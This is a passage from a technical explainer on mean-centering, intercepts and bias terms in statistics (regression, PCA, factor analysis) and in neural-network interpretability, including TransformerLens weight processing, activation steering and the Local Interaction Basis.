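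Snee and Marquardt replied in the same year that collinearity diagnostics depend on the domain of prediction, meaning the range of inputs for which people will use the model. If nobody will use it near x = 0, the uncertainty there does no harm. Friendly and Kwan take a similar position in *Where's Waldo?*, calling diagnostics that include the intercept useless unless the intercept has a real interpretation and the origin lies within the range of the predictors. Their example regresses the fuel economy of cars on weight, engine size, model year and other properties. Its intercept is −14.6 miles per gallon, the prediction for a car from 1900 with no weight, cylinders or horsepower.

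*A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* agrees with Belsley because a combination of predictors that hardly varies also makes the slopes of those predictors uncertain. This reason applies even when the intercept is of no interest.

Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, show that both sides are partly right. In the four-point example, the slope's standard error is about 6.0 both before and after centering. The intercept's standard error falls from about 18 to 0.5, because after centering the intercept is the height of the line at the average x. Marquardt and Snee are right that the 18 is harmless if nobody needs a prediction at zero. But a condition number of 1 would be misleading, as Belsley argues, because a standard error of 6.0 is too large to estimate a slope of 0.5. The raw condition number of 72.5 isn't decisive either, because it leaves out the noise in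 y. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, the slope's standard error would be 0.006 with the same x values. A researcher who wants to know whether the slope is well determined should therefore look at its standard error before either condition number.

The dispute continues. Velilla (2018), in *A Note on Collinearity Diagnostics and Centering*, found no fully clear explanation in the literature of why centered diagnostics miss some sources of instability. García-García, Bazán Guzmán and Salmerón-Gómez (2026), in *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models*, reviewed 120 applications of ridge-type methods to models for counts, yes-or-no outcomes and similar data. In 24 of them, the researchers had removed the intercept or centered the data before testing, so the test could not have revealed collinearity with the intercept. None of the 120 explicitly tested for it. The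 review recommends against centering before diagnosis, but it does not establish how many of the 24 analyses had this collinearity.

### When predictors multiply each other

Centering has a more visible effect in models with an *interaction*, a term that multiplies two predictors. Suppose y = u·v exactly, u averages 10 and v averages 2. Writing u′ and v′ for the deviations from these averages gives

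u·v = (10 + u′)(2 + v′) = 20 + 2u′ + 10v′ + u′v′

A regression of y on u, v and u·v would give u a coefficient of 0 before centering and 2 afterwards. The first coefficient is the effect of u when v is zero, and the second is its effect when v is at its average. Both versions have an interaction coefficient of 1 and make the same prediction for every row.

Echambadi and Hess (2007), in *Mean-Centering Does Not Alleviate Collinearity Problems in Moderated Multiple Regression Models*, proved the general result. If the raw model has coefficients a1 for u and a3 for the product uv, centering changes the coefficient of u to a1 + a3·v̄. They illustrated this with 10,203 consumer evaluations of brand extensions, which are products sold under an established brand in a category new to that brand. The two predictors were how easily the new product could substitute for the old one and the perceived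 quality of the brand.

| | Raw | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of substitutability | −0.047 | 0.132 |
| Its standard error | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Interaction coefficient | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Correlation of substitutability with the product term | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| R² | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Echambadi and Hess show that the coefficient changes sign because centering changes which effect it measures, not because centering corrects for collinearity. The raw coefficient describes brands with a quality of zero, and the centered one describes brands of average quality, which is 5.2 on a seven-point scale. Anyone can compute the second effect and its standard error from the raw regression and get the same values. Centering also doesn't change the determinant of the matrix that least squares has to invert, so the matrix remains just as close to singular.

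Many researchers nevertheless centered their predictors because they believed it cured collinearity. Echambadi and Hess examined 70 papers that used centering, published in nine marketing journals between 1994 and 2004. Only four mentioned that centering had changed what the coefficients meant.

Iacobucci and Schneider (2017), in *Mean centering, multicollinearity, and moderators in multiple regression*, defend centering on other grounds. They argue that it can clarify the individual coefficients and that leaving R² unchanged is an advantage. This is compatible with the proofs. Centering does lower the correlation between a predictor and the product term, and it does reduce the standard error. But the standard error is smaller because the coefficient now estimates the effect at average quality, where the data contain plenty of brands, instead of at zero, where there may be none. Echambadi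 and Hess say only that centering gives a different interpretation, not necessarily a better one. On a scale that starts at 1, though, a value of zero can't occur, so the centered coefficient is more useful to report.

*When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) reports a model in which response time interacts with perspective taking, both with and without centering. It notes that centering doesn't change the interaction coefficient or the fit, and that it lets readers interpret the other coefficients at the sample mean.

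### Principal components with and without centering

Principal component analysis (PCA) has no output to predict. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes it as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so standard PCA centers the data first. Uncentered PCA skips this step and ranks directions by their mean square, the average squared distance from zero.

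If C is the covariance matrix and μ the mean, the uncentered method works with the matrix C + μμᵀ. Along a unit vector v, the mean square is

variance along v + (v·μ)²

The neuron's input x1 has variance 1 and mean 10, so its mean square is 101. Its input x2 has variance 4 and mean 0, so its mean square is 4. If the two inputs are uncorrelated, centered PCA puts the x2 axis first, with 80% of the variance, while uncentered PCA puts the x1 axis first, with 96% of the mean square. Uncentered PCA would also put the x2 axis first if the mean of x1 were below √3 (about 1.7).

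In this example, the first uncentered component points exactly along the mean. In general it only comes close, and a short argument gives a limit on the difference. Let V be the largest variance in any direction. A unit vector at angle θ to the mean has a mean square of at most V + ‖μ‖²cos²θ. The mean's own direction has a mean square of ‖μ‖² plus the variance along it. The first component must have at least as large a mean square as the mean's direction, so

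sin²θ ≤ (V − variance along μ)/‖μ‖²

The first uncentered component points nearly along the mean when the squared length of the mean is much larger than the largest variance in any direction. *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009) gives exact results and further bounds for centered and uncentered PCA.

The mean doesn't have to be huge for this to happen. In *prcomp(X,center=F) ??*, a mailing-list reply about the statistics program R, Oksanen uses two variables with means 1 and 3, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The direction of greatest variance lies at 45 degrees to the first axis, but the first uncentered component lies at 69.0 degrees, close to the mean's 71.6. In two dimensions, the second component must be perpendicular to the first, so neither uncentered component lies along the direction of greatest variance.

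Oksanen points out that the new variables from an uncentered analysis are orthogonal but can still be correlated. Orthogonal means that their product averages zero, so their covariance is minus the product of their means. This is zero only if at least one of the means is zero. In this example, their correlation is about 0.49 in absolute value.

An uncentered analysis can be appropriate when zero is meaningful in the data, as it is for counts. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* lists several methods that people apply to uncentered data, including nonnegative matrix factorization. But the first component's share of the total in an uncentered analysis is not a share of variance, and a very large share may mean only that the data are far from zero.

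### Intercepts and means in factor analysis

Factor analysis explains observed scores by a few hidden variables, such as results on several mathematics tests by a single ability. The model for one person's scores x is

x = ν + Λη + ε

Here η holds the hidden factors, the matrix Λ holds the *loadings* (how strongly each score depends on each factor), ν holds one intercept per score, and ε is noise with mean zero. If the factors have mean κ, the scores have mean ν + Λκ.

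No amount of data can separate the two terms of this average. For any vector c,

ν + Λη = (ν − Λc) + Λ(η + c)

so raising every person's factors by c and lowering the intercepts by Λc gives exactly the same scores. This is the identity that moves a constant between the input of a network layer and its bias term. In a layer, however, anyone can measure the average input. Here the factors are hidden, so there is no measured average to fall back on. (A sparse autoencoder, whose decoder bias takes the place of ν, raises a related problem.)

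Suppose three tests have loadings 2, 1 and 1 on one ability and average scores of 50, 30 and 20. One common convention sets the average ability to zero, which makes the intercepts 50, 30 and 20. Another sets the first intercept to zero, which makes the average ability 25 and the other intercepts 5 and −5. Both conventions fit equally well, and neither value for the average ability measures how able these people are.

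Groups can be compared on ability only by assuming that the tests have the same intercepts in each group. Suppose a second group scores 52, 31 and 21 on average. The differences of 2, 1 and 1 match the loadings, so the second group's ability may be higher by 1. Alternatively, both groups may have the same ability and the second group's intercepts may be higher by 2, 1 and 1, perhaps because its members got easier versions of the tests. Assuming equal intercepts rules out the second explanation and gives the difference in ability a definite value. Under this assumption, two people with the same ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith included equal intercepts, together with equal loadings, in what he called strong factorial invariance.

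The data provide only a partial test of the condition. If the differences had been 2, 1 and 3, no single change in ability could explain all three. The simplest explanation would be an ability difference of 1 and a third test that is two points easier for the second group. But an ability difference of 3, with the first test four points harder for that group and the second two points harder, would fit just as well. Preferring the first explanation means assuming that most of the tests are equally hard for both groups. And if the intercepts differ in exact proportion to the loadings, as in the earlier example of easier tests, that difference can't be detected from the averages.

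### What survives a change of origin

All of these debates concern measuring a variable from a new zero point, which changes some results but not others.

| Analysis | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with an intercept | Predictions, slopes and their standard errors, R² relative to ȳ | Intercept and its standard error, condition number |
| Regression through the origin | None of the main results | Slope, predictions, R² |
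| Ridge regression | Slopes and predictions, if b is unpenalized | Slopes and predictions, if b is penalized |
| Regression with an interaction | Predictions, interaction coefficient | Coefficients of the separate predictors |
| PCA | Centered components and their variances | Uncentered components |
| Factor analysis | Loadings; group differences in factor means, if intercepts are equal | Intercepts and factor means |

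The row for interactions assumes that the model also includes both predictors separately. Without them, a change of origin would alter the predictions too.

A result in the right-hand column can still be worth reporting if zero is a meaningful value. In a drug trial with a placebo group, for example, the intercept estimates the outcome at a dose of zero, which is what the placebo patients received. For a test score or a year, zero is usually an arbitrary point on the scale.

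If we change the origin of x1 in the example neuron and adjust the bias term to compensate, the weight on x1 and the output stay the same, but the contribution of x1 changes. That contribution therefore has no definite value without a chosen reference point.

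## Subtracting the mean

Mean-centering subtracts the average activation μ from each activation x, which makes the average the reference point. Researchers center activations before principal component analysis, before training many SAEs, in some kinds of ablation, and when building vectors to steer a model's behavior. Replacing x with x − μ inside a network changes what the network computes, so preserving its behavior takes a second step.

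### Folding the mean into the next bias

The second step adds Wμ to the bias term of the layer that reads x, so the pre-activation stays the same, by the identity given earlier. The example neuron's bias term becomes its effective bias, 1. Every layer or neuron that reads x needs its own correction. If a second neuron reads the same two inputs with weights −0.2 and 1 and has a bias of 3, its bias becomes 3 − 0.2·10 = 1. A layer without a bias parameter needs one added, equal to Wμ.

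Normalization limits where the mean can be subtracted and folded into the next bias. Suppose the residual stream holds (10, 2) at one token and (10, −2) at another, and an RMSNorm step without a learned scale comes before the next weight matrix W. RMSNorm turns the two vectors into (1.39, 0.28) and (1.39, −0.28). If μ = (10, 0) is subtracted first, the results are (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). The second entry is now about five times as large, and a fixed bias can't correct this because the entry's sign differs between the tokens. If the mean is subtracted after normalization, it is (1.39, 0), and adding W times this vector to the next bias compensates exactly.

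Most analyses subtract μ from a copy of the activations and study the copy, without running the network on the centered activations. This is harmless in itself, but the correction to the bias matters when someone makes a claim about what the next layer does with the centered vector.

### Averages that LayerNorm and softmax discard

Researchers also speak of centering a model's weights. This operation needs no dataset, and it is exact for other reasons.

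LayerNorm computes m, the average of the entries in a token's vector, and subtracts it from each entry. Adding 5 to every entry of (3, 1, 2) gives (8, 6, 7), but subtracting m turns both vectors into (1, −1, 0). A model that applies LayerNorm before every layer therefore can't use the component of the residual stream that is equal in all entries. One can remove this component in advance by centering each vector that the weights write into the stream, so that the vector's entries sum to zero.

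Subtracting the mean of each vector's own entries does not remove the mean activation vector across inputs. The entries of (10, 1, 1) and (10, 3, −1) both average 4, and subtracting 4 from each entry leaves (6, −3, −3) and (6, −1, −5). The mean of these two vectors is (6, −2, −4), and their first entry is still a large constant.

Softmax, the function that turns a model's word scores (*logits*) into probabilities, has a similar property:

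pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding c to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the average word vector from every word vector in the unembedding, the model's last weight matrix, therefore doesn't change the probabilities either. Suppose a vocabulary has three words and one attention head adds 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0 to their logits. Centering changes these contributions to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The centered values describe the head's effect on the prediction better, because the original values make it seem to support all three words strongly. Centering doesn't change the difference between any two words' logits, so it matters only when attributing a single logit.

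TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, uses both facts. According to its documentation of the *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, it can process a model in four steps:

- It folds LayerNorm's learned scale and offset into the weights and bias of the next layer.
- It centers the weights that write to the residual stream.
- It centers the unembedding, which changes the logits but not the log probabilities.
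- It moves the value biases of the attention heads, whose effect doesn't depend on the attention pattern, into one output bias per layer.

These steps don't suit every architecture. RMSNorm doesn't subtract m, so centering the weights of a Llama-style model would change its output. The library's loading code, which appears in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, also doesn't center the unembedding if a model caps its logits before the softmax, because shifting the logits before the cap changes the probabilities. For example, the cap 30·tanh(z/30) turns logits of 20 and 10 into 17.5 and 9.6, a gap of 7.8, but subtracting 15 from both first makes the capped gap 9.9. The same code doesn't center the writing weights of OLMo 2, since that model normalizes each layer's output instead of its input.

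The library applied this processing by default until *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the processing. When an analysis divides a logit among the model's parts, the contributions computed from the original weights still add up to that logit, but they include amounts that every other word receives too. The library's guide to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* calls such attributions "wrong", which is a little strong. A researcher who moves an old script to the new loader without requesting the processing may get different attributions even though the model's predictions are the same.

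### What a shared mean does to cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A large shared mean pushes it toward 1, as three pairs of inputs to the example neuron show.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Cosine after subtracting (10, 0) |
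|---|---|---|
| (11, 2) and (9, 2) | 0.999 | 0.6 |
| (11, 2) and (11, −2) | 0.94 | −0.6 |
| (11, 2) and (9, −2) | 0.92 | −1 |

The last two inputs deviate from the mean in exactly opposite ways, but their raw cosine is 0.92. For unrelated inputs, the deviations cancel on average, and the typical cosine is about

‖μ‖² / (average squared length)

For the neuron's inputs this is 100/105, or 0.95. It is the square of the ratio that Cao and colleagues tracked in Qwen3-0.6B.

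*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined the effect in four early transformers, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, the average cosine similarity was 0.98, and one of the 768 dimensions contributed 99.6% of it. Older word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, had averages of 0.10 to 0.13.

Cosine similarity can still be useful when its average is high. A nearly constant dimension adds about the same amount to every cosine, so the other dimensions still determine which pairs are more alike, and the three pairs in the table keep their order. A dimension with a large variance does more damage because it can determine the order alone. To find out which kind they had, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dimensions that contributed most and checked how well cosines computed from the remaining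 dimensions predicted the original ones. In the final layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the originals after one dimension was deleted. In the second-to-last layer of GPT-2, they explained 97% after one dimension was deleted, but 35% after three were.

Subtracting the mean repairs only the first kind of damage. The researchers found that centering made cosines agree much better with human ratings of word similarity in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still dominated. Standardizing, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, worked best overall. The extreme values tended to occur at the first position and at periods, like the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, so subtracting a global mean hardly corrects them.

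### Steering with a centered vector

*Activation steering* adds a vector to a model's activations while it generates text, in order to push the text toward some property. A simple way to get such a vector is to average the activations over texts that have the property. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, argue that this average consists mostly of material unrelated to the property. They write the activation at token i of the target texts as

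xᵢ = αᵢf + μ + vᵢ

where f is the direction they want, αᵢ is its strength, μ is the mean that all activations share, and vᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that token. (They call μ a bias.) If the vᵢ average out, the target average approaches αf + μ. They estimate μ by averaging over a sample of text like the model's training data, and subtract it.

Suppose μ has length 10 and αf is perpendicular to it with length 1. Scaling the uncentered average to length 5 and adding it to an activation moves the activation about 0.5 along f and almost 5 along μ. The centered vector, scaled to the same length, moves it 5 along f.

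The researchers averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and decoded each average into tokens. Without centering, all three genres gave the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centering, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "magical", science fiction gave "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious" and "cheering".

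They then tested steering itself on three tasks.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 small continued toxic comments. A centered vector from affectionate text reduced toxicity more than the same vector without centering. It also did better than an existing method that subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". A centered vector from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, so the choice of target texts gave some control over the result.

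In the second, the model continued stories from one genre while a centered vector pushed it toward another. Words typical of the new genre became more frequent, and words typical of the old one became less frequent. The baseline was an unsteered model, so the comparison shows that the vectors work but not how much centering contributes.

The third gives the clearest measurement. The vector was meant to make GPT-J-6B carry out a task, such as answering "England:" with "London". At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% without centering and 45.7% with it. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, while the other four improved only slightly.

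Centering did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most at layers where activations are least evenly spread around zero, but how uneven a layer's activations were did not predict how much centering helped. Describing activations as a fixed mean plus a concept is therefore incomplete.

### Differences already cancel the mean

Many steering methods subtract one average from another, as in "Love" minus "Hate". For any two groups A and B,

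(μ_A − μ) − (μ_B − μ) = μ_A − μ_B

so centering both averages first changes nothing. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that such methods work partly because they center implicitly. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) makes the relation explicit for a task with inputs A, B and C and the answer C + B − A. It defines the vector for a given value of B − A as the average activation over inputs with that value, minus the overall mean. Swapping one such vector for another is then the same as steering with a difference of averages. A difference does have its own side effect, because "Love" minus "Hate" also pushes the model away from whatever is specific to "Hate".

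The effect of subtracting the mean can also be described in terms of sparse dictionary features. Suppose one feature is active at strength 10 on 99% of tokens and another at strength 10 on 1% of them. They contribute 9.9 and 0.1 to the mean, so subtracting it removes nearly all of the first feature and almost none of the second. Perhaps centering helps steering mainly by cancelling features that are active on almost every token. This would explain why using the difference between two averages also works, since both averages contain such features at similar strengths. The steering experiments above don't distinguish this explanation from a single offset, and the two explanations are the same for a feature that never varies.

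Even when a constant cancels in the algebra, it can still determine the direction. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, steer CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by amplifying the active features of an SAE. They decode the features with and without amplification and take the difference, so the decoder bias c drops out. But the SAE computed those features from x − c, and the result turns out to be

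x + α(x − c) + reconstruction error

With c close to the mean, this moves each image further from the average image. For the input (11, 2) with c = (10, 0), α = 0.5 and no error, the result is (11.5, 3). If c were zero, the result would be (16.5, 3), and most of the change would be in the direction of the mean. With one version of CLIP, the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 64.0% to 68.1%.

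### Which mean?

The formula for μ does not specify which texts to average, which token positions to include or how much weight each group gets. Recent papers differ on these choices.

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) build emotion vectors for three vision-language models. They adapt a method that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For stories, they average activations from the 50th token onward. They subtract the mean of six emotion averages (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and then remove the main directions along which neutral material varies. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) instead subtracts the mean over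 48 emotions, including boredom, nostalgia and triumph.

The choice of emotions affects every vector. Suppose activations along some direction reflect pleasantness, with happiness at 1, surprise at 0 and the other four emotions at −1. The mean of the six is −0.5, so subtracting it moves surprise to 0.5 and makes it look mildly pleasant. In a set with as many pleasant emotions as unpleasant ones, surprise could have stayed at 0.

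Class balance also affects the mean. If 90 calm texts each score 0 on some direction and 10 angry texts each score 10, the mean over all texts is 1, but the mean of the two class averages is 5. The angry texts are 9 above the first mean and 5 above the second. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean of the class averages, so a class with more examples doesn't get more weight. Across three language models, subtracting this mean gave better steering vectors than subtracting the average of a single contrasting class.

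Equal weights don't help if the examples of a concept differ from the rest in some other respect. Xenos and colleagues tested this by drawing about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. The score of vectors centered on the mean of class averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306 (the maximum is 2), and the vectors had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, so they mostly represented topic. Deleting that direction raised the score to 0.583, so the vectors still contained the concept. A further step that favors directions in which the target class varies more than the others gave a score of 0.543 without any topic labels.

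Token positions can add a much cruder error. A massive activation of 2,557 at the first token adds about 128 to the average of a 20-token text and about 26 to that of a 100-token text. Subtracting the average of the long texts from that of the short ones then leaves a difference of about 102 in that dimension, due only to text length. Leaving out the first tokens, as Xing and colleagues do for stories, avoids most of this error.

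Centering does not make results independent of the dataset either. Xing and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities among their six vectors across conditions. The patterns matched closely when two architectures were given the same stories or images (median score 0.95), but less closely when one architecture was given material from two different sources (0.66), even though each set of vectors had its own mean subtracted. The practical effect may be smaller than this suggests, since vectors from stories and vectors from faces had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 with each other in the same model but steered it in much the same way.

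*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) standardized word representations using the mean and standard deviation of its own sentences, then compared the ranking of similarities before and after. For Llama 2, the rank correlation was 0.96 on naturalistic English sentences but 0.65 on neutral ones, so standardizing changed the ranking much more for the neutral sentences.

### When the mean contains the signal

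The reference texts may contain the very property that an analyst is looking for. If a share p of them belongs to the target group A and the rest to a group B, the centered vector for A is

μ_A − (p·μ_A + (1 − p)·μ_B) = (1 − p)(μ_A − μ_B)

If 10% of the reference texts have the property, the vector keeps 90% of its length, but if 90% have it, the vector keeps only 10%, and noise in the averages can easily obscure it. If every reference text has the property, nothing remains. For example, an analyst who collects only angry texts, subtracts their mean and then looks for anger will find only variations in how angry the texts are.

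Subtracting the mean activation on general text from the mean activation on sports stories leaves everything that sports stories have in common, including that they are stories. Subtracting the mean activation on stories in many genres instead leaves mainly the sport. The second vector is better for finding a representation of sport, but the first may be better for making a model write sports stories.

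The clearest case is the shift that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly fine-tuned models, because that shift is itself a difference between two means. Suppose that on unrelated text, the original model's activations along the topic direction average 0 and the fine-tuned model's average 6, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Two analysts could both accurately report that they mean-centered these activations and still get different results. The first centers each model on its own mean, so both averages become 0 and the analyst finds no change along this direction. The second subtracts the original model's mean from both and finds that the fine-tuned model's average is six standard deviations from the original's.

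Checking that the centered network still works would not expose the problem. If the first analyst folds each mean into the next bias after any normalization, both models produce exactly the same outputs as before. The effect of fine-tuning is still in the network, but it is now a difference between two bias terms, where someone analyzing activations will not find it.

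## Adding a coordinate that is always one

Mean-centering can hide part of a network's behavior in its bias terms. Adding a homogeneous coordinate, set to one, to a layer's input instead makes the bias term one more column of the weight matrix, so any method that works on matrices also applies to the bias. The layer still computes the same function, but only if the coordinate stays equal to one.

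### The augmented matrix

Put a 1 in front of the activation x, put b in front of W as an extra column, and add a top row that copies the 1 to the next layer. With a semicolon between rows, this gives

[1, 0; b, W] · (1, x) = (1, b + Wx)

For the example neuron, the bottom row is (−4, 0.5, 1) and the input (11, 2) becomes (1, 11, 2). Their product is −4 + 5.5 + 2 = 3.5, as before.

A change of origin becomes a matrix as well. If I is the identity matrix, then H = [1, 0; −μ, I] turns (1, x) into (1, x − μ). To keep the output the same, multiply the layer's matrix by the inverse of H:

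[1, 0; b, W] · [1, 0; μ, I] = [1, 0; b + Wμ, W]

The first column now holds the effective bias, and the neuron's row changes from (−4, 0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5, 1). A single matrix multiplication therefore moves a constant between a layer's input and its bias term.

Layers add their outputs to a residual stream, so a layer that writes to the stream must instead have zeros in its top row. Otherwise, each of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers would add its own 1, and the stream's constant would grow from 1 to 25.

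### Why biases can disappear from the equations

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They list leaving out biases among their superficial simplifications, since an extra dimension that is always one could always restore the biases. They add that biases in such models "mostly multiply out" into biases on the logits.

The *value bias* of an attention head shows how this happens. A head takes a weighted sum of value vectors, W_V x, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. With a value bias b_V and an output bias b_O, it writes

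W_O Σ p·(W_V x + b_V) + b_O = W_O Σ p·W_V x + (W_O b_V + b_O)

The value bias comes out of the sum because the attention weights add up to one. Suppose the value is a single number, with W_O = 2, b_V = 3 and b_O = 1. The biases then add 2·3 + 1 = 7 to the output, whether the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5. When a layer has several heads, each one adds its own W_O b_V to the layer's output bias.

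The residual stream then carries this fixed vector to the unembedding, where it adds a fixed amount to each word's logit. Later heads that read the vector also pass it on as a constant. Its effect is not always constant, however, because it can also enter a later head's queries and keys, where it can change which tokens receive attention.

The value bias cannot be folded into the output bias if something rescales the weighted sum, as text-dependent gates like those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues can do. In the example, the value bias would then contribute 3 when the gate is at 0.5 and 0.6 when it is at 0.1, so a fixed output bias could not replace it.

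### The Local Interaction Basis, step by step

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues use the extra coordinate throughout their analysis. They look for a basis for each layer's activations in which every direction affects later layers and interacts with only a few directions in the next layer. They assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

They first fold in the biases, for two reasons. A layer without a separate bias returns zero when its whole input is zero, which simplifies integrated gradients, the attribution method they use to measure interactions. Folding also makes centering a linear operation.

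Next they center the activations with the matrix H, which turns the neuron's input (1, 11, 2) into (1, 1, 2). The constant itself must not be centered. Its mean is one, so subtracting the mean would leave zero. (The paper's printed formula for H overlooks this exception, but its later steps rely on the constant being there.)

They then rotate the activations onto their principal components, drop directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to a variance of one. If the neuron's two inputs are uncorrelated, their axes already are the principal components. Dividing by the standard deviations, 1 and 2, gives (1, 1, 1). With z1 and z2 for the rescaled deviations, the neuron's pre-activation is

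1 + 0.5·z1 + 2·z2

The last rotation uses gradients, which measure how strongly the next layer's features respond to each direction. The method collects these gradients over many inputs and finds their singular vectors, the directions that account for most of the response. It drops directions with almost no effect and scales the others by their importance. Because computing the gradients requires the next layer's new features, the method starts at the last layer and works backward.

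For the example neuron, the gradient is (0.5, 2) when the neuron is on and zero when it is off. Only the inputs' component along the direction (0.24, 0.97) affects the output, so the method replaces the two inputs with one feature and keeps the constant as a separate coordinate.

If this rotation included the constant, the gradient would be (1, 0.5, 2), because the neuron's sensitivity to the constant is its effective bias. The leading direction would then be (0.44, 0.22, 0.87), a mixture of the constant and the two inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the constant out of the rotation to keep it "isolated and unchanged".

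The method did well on small networks. In five transformers trained on modular addition, the researchers looked for middle-layer features that seemed to have no effect on later layers. They found about 14 with ordinary principal components and 3 with the new coordinates. In five small image classifiers, the new coordinates always needed fewer connections between layers to preserve accuracy. The new coordinates also isolated a direction that separates animals from vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised one classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

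The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions without raising the loss by more than 0.1, but principal components did almost as well, and most of the new features were no easier to interpret. The researchers suspect that their assumption about the number of features is wrong for language models. The results don't show whether folding in the biases helped or hurt, because both sets of coordinates had the biases folded in.

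In GPT-2 small, the extra coordinate contains little of the constant part, because a coordinate that equals one everywhere cannot represent averages that differ between positions. In the middle of the network, token position explained about 97% of the variance in the four leading directions, and the first of these mainly marked the start of the text.

### Protecting the one

The formula in *The Local Interaction Basis* applies the nonlinearity to the whole augmented vector. This is harmless with ReLU, which leaves 1 unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. GELU turns 1 into 0.84, and a second and third application reduce it to 0.67 and 0.50. After three layers, the next layer's bias terms would have half their proper effect. The SiLU function in Llama-style models turns 1 into 0.73.

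Changing the top-left entry of the matrix from 1 to about 1.145 would keep the coordinate at 1, because GELU maps that value back to 1. Letting the coordinate skip the nonlinearity is simpler.

Normalization does more damage, because its effect differs between tokens. RMSNorm would turn the constant in (1, 10, 2) into 0.17 and the constant in (1, 1, 2) into 0.71, so the next layer's bias would be about four times as strong at the second token. LayerNorm can remove the constant entirely. The entries of (1, 0, 2) average 1, so subtracting the average turns the constant into 0. The constant also changes the other entries, because it is included in the average and the root mean square. An exact version must therefore leave the constant unchanged and exclude it from both calculations.

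The matrix [1, 0; b_LN, diag(γ)] represents LayerNorm's learned scale and offset exactly, where diag(γ) has the scales on its diagonal. Only LayerNorm's division varies by token, so Elhage and colleagues say one can merge LayerNorm into neighboring weights "up to a variable scaling".

Bushnaq and colleagues handle the division by splitting normalization into two steps. The first computes the variance and carries it as a separate entry, and the second uses it to divide the other features. They keep the variance out of their rotations too, because it depends on every input feature and affects every output feature. Their transformer therefore has two entries that need special treatment, the constant and the variance.

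### Why one and not ten?

Nothing in the algebra requires the constant to be 1. If it is k, the extra column becomes b/k and the layer computes the same function. Suppose a neuron has one input, with W = 3 and b = 4:

| Constant | Augmented row | Direction of the row | Length of the row | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (40, 3) | (0.997, 0.07) | 40.1 | 1,609 |
| 1 | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) | 5 | 25 |
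| 10 | (0.4, 3) | (0.13, 0.99) | 3.03 | 9.16 |

If a matrix has a single row, its singular vector is the row's direction and its singular value is the row's length. The neuron seems to depend almost entirely on its bias when the constant is 0.1, and almost entirely on its input when the constant is 10. But for any given input, its output is the same with either constant as it is with a constant of 1.

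A penalty on squared weights has the same problem if it includes the extra column. For a bias of 4, the penalty is 16 if the constant is 1, but only 0.16 if the constant is 10. Comparing the size of a bias with the size of a weight therefore requires a reason for the chosen constant. One could set it to the typical size of the other activations, for example, but this is still a convention.

### When rotation mixes the constant with a feature

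A rotation that changes the first entry, which is always one, spreads that constant over several new coordinates. This loses no information, since the rotation can be reversed, but it becomes a problem if an analyst then drops the coordinates that seem unimportant.

If the neuron's input x1 has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, an uncentered principal component analysis of (1, x1) finds a first direction of about (0.10, 0.995), with a mean square of 102. The other direction has a mean square of only 0.01, but dropping it makes the constant coordinate vary with x1. Its reconstructed value is roughly x1/10, or more precisely 1.09 when x1 is 11 and 0.89 when x1 is 9.

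The bias of −4 now multiplies a number that rises with x1, which cancels most of the neuron's response to x1. The neuron's slope falls from 0.5 to about 0.10, close to what a regression through the origin gave on the same inputs. This happens even though the approximation reproduces (1, x1) with a very small average error. Centering x1 first and keeping the constant out of the rotation prevents the problem.

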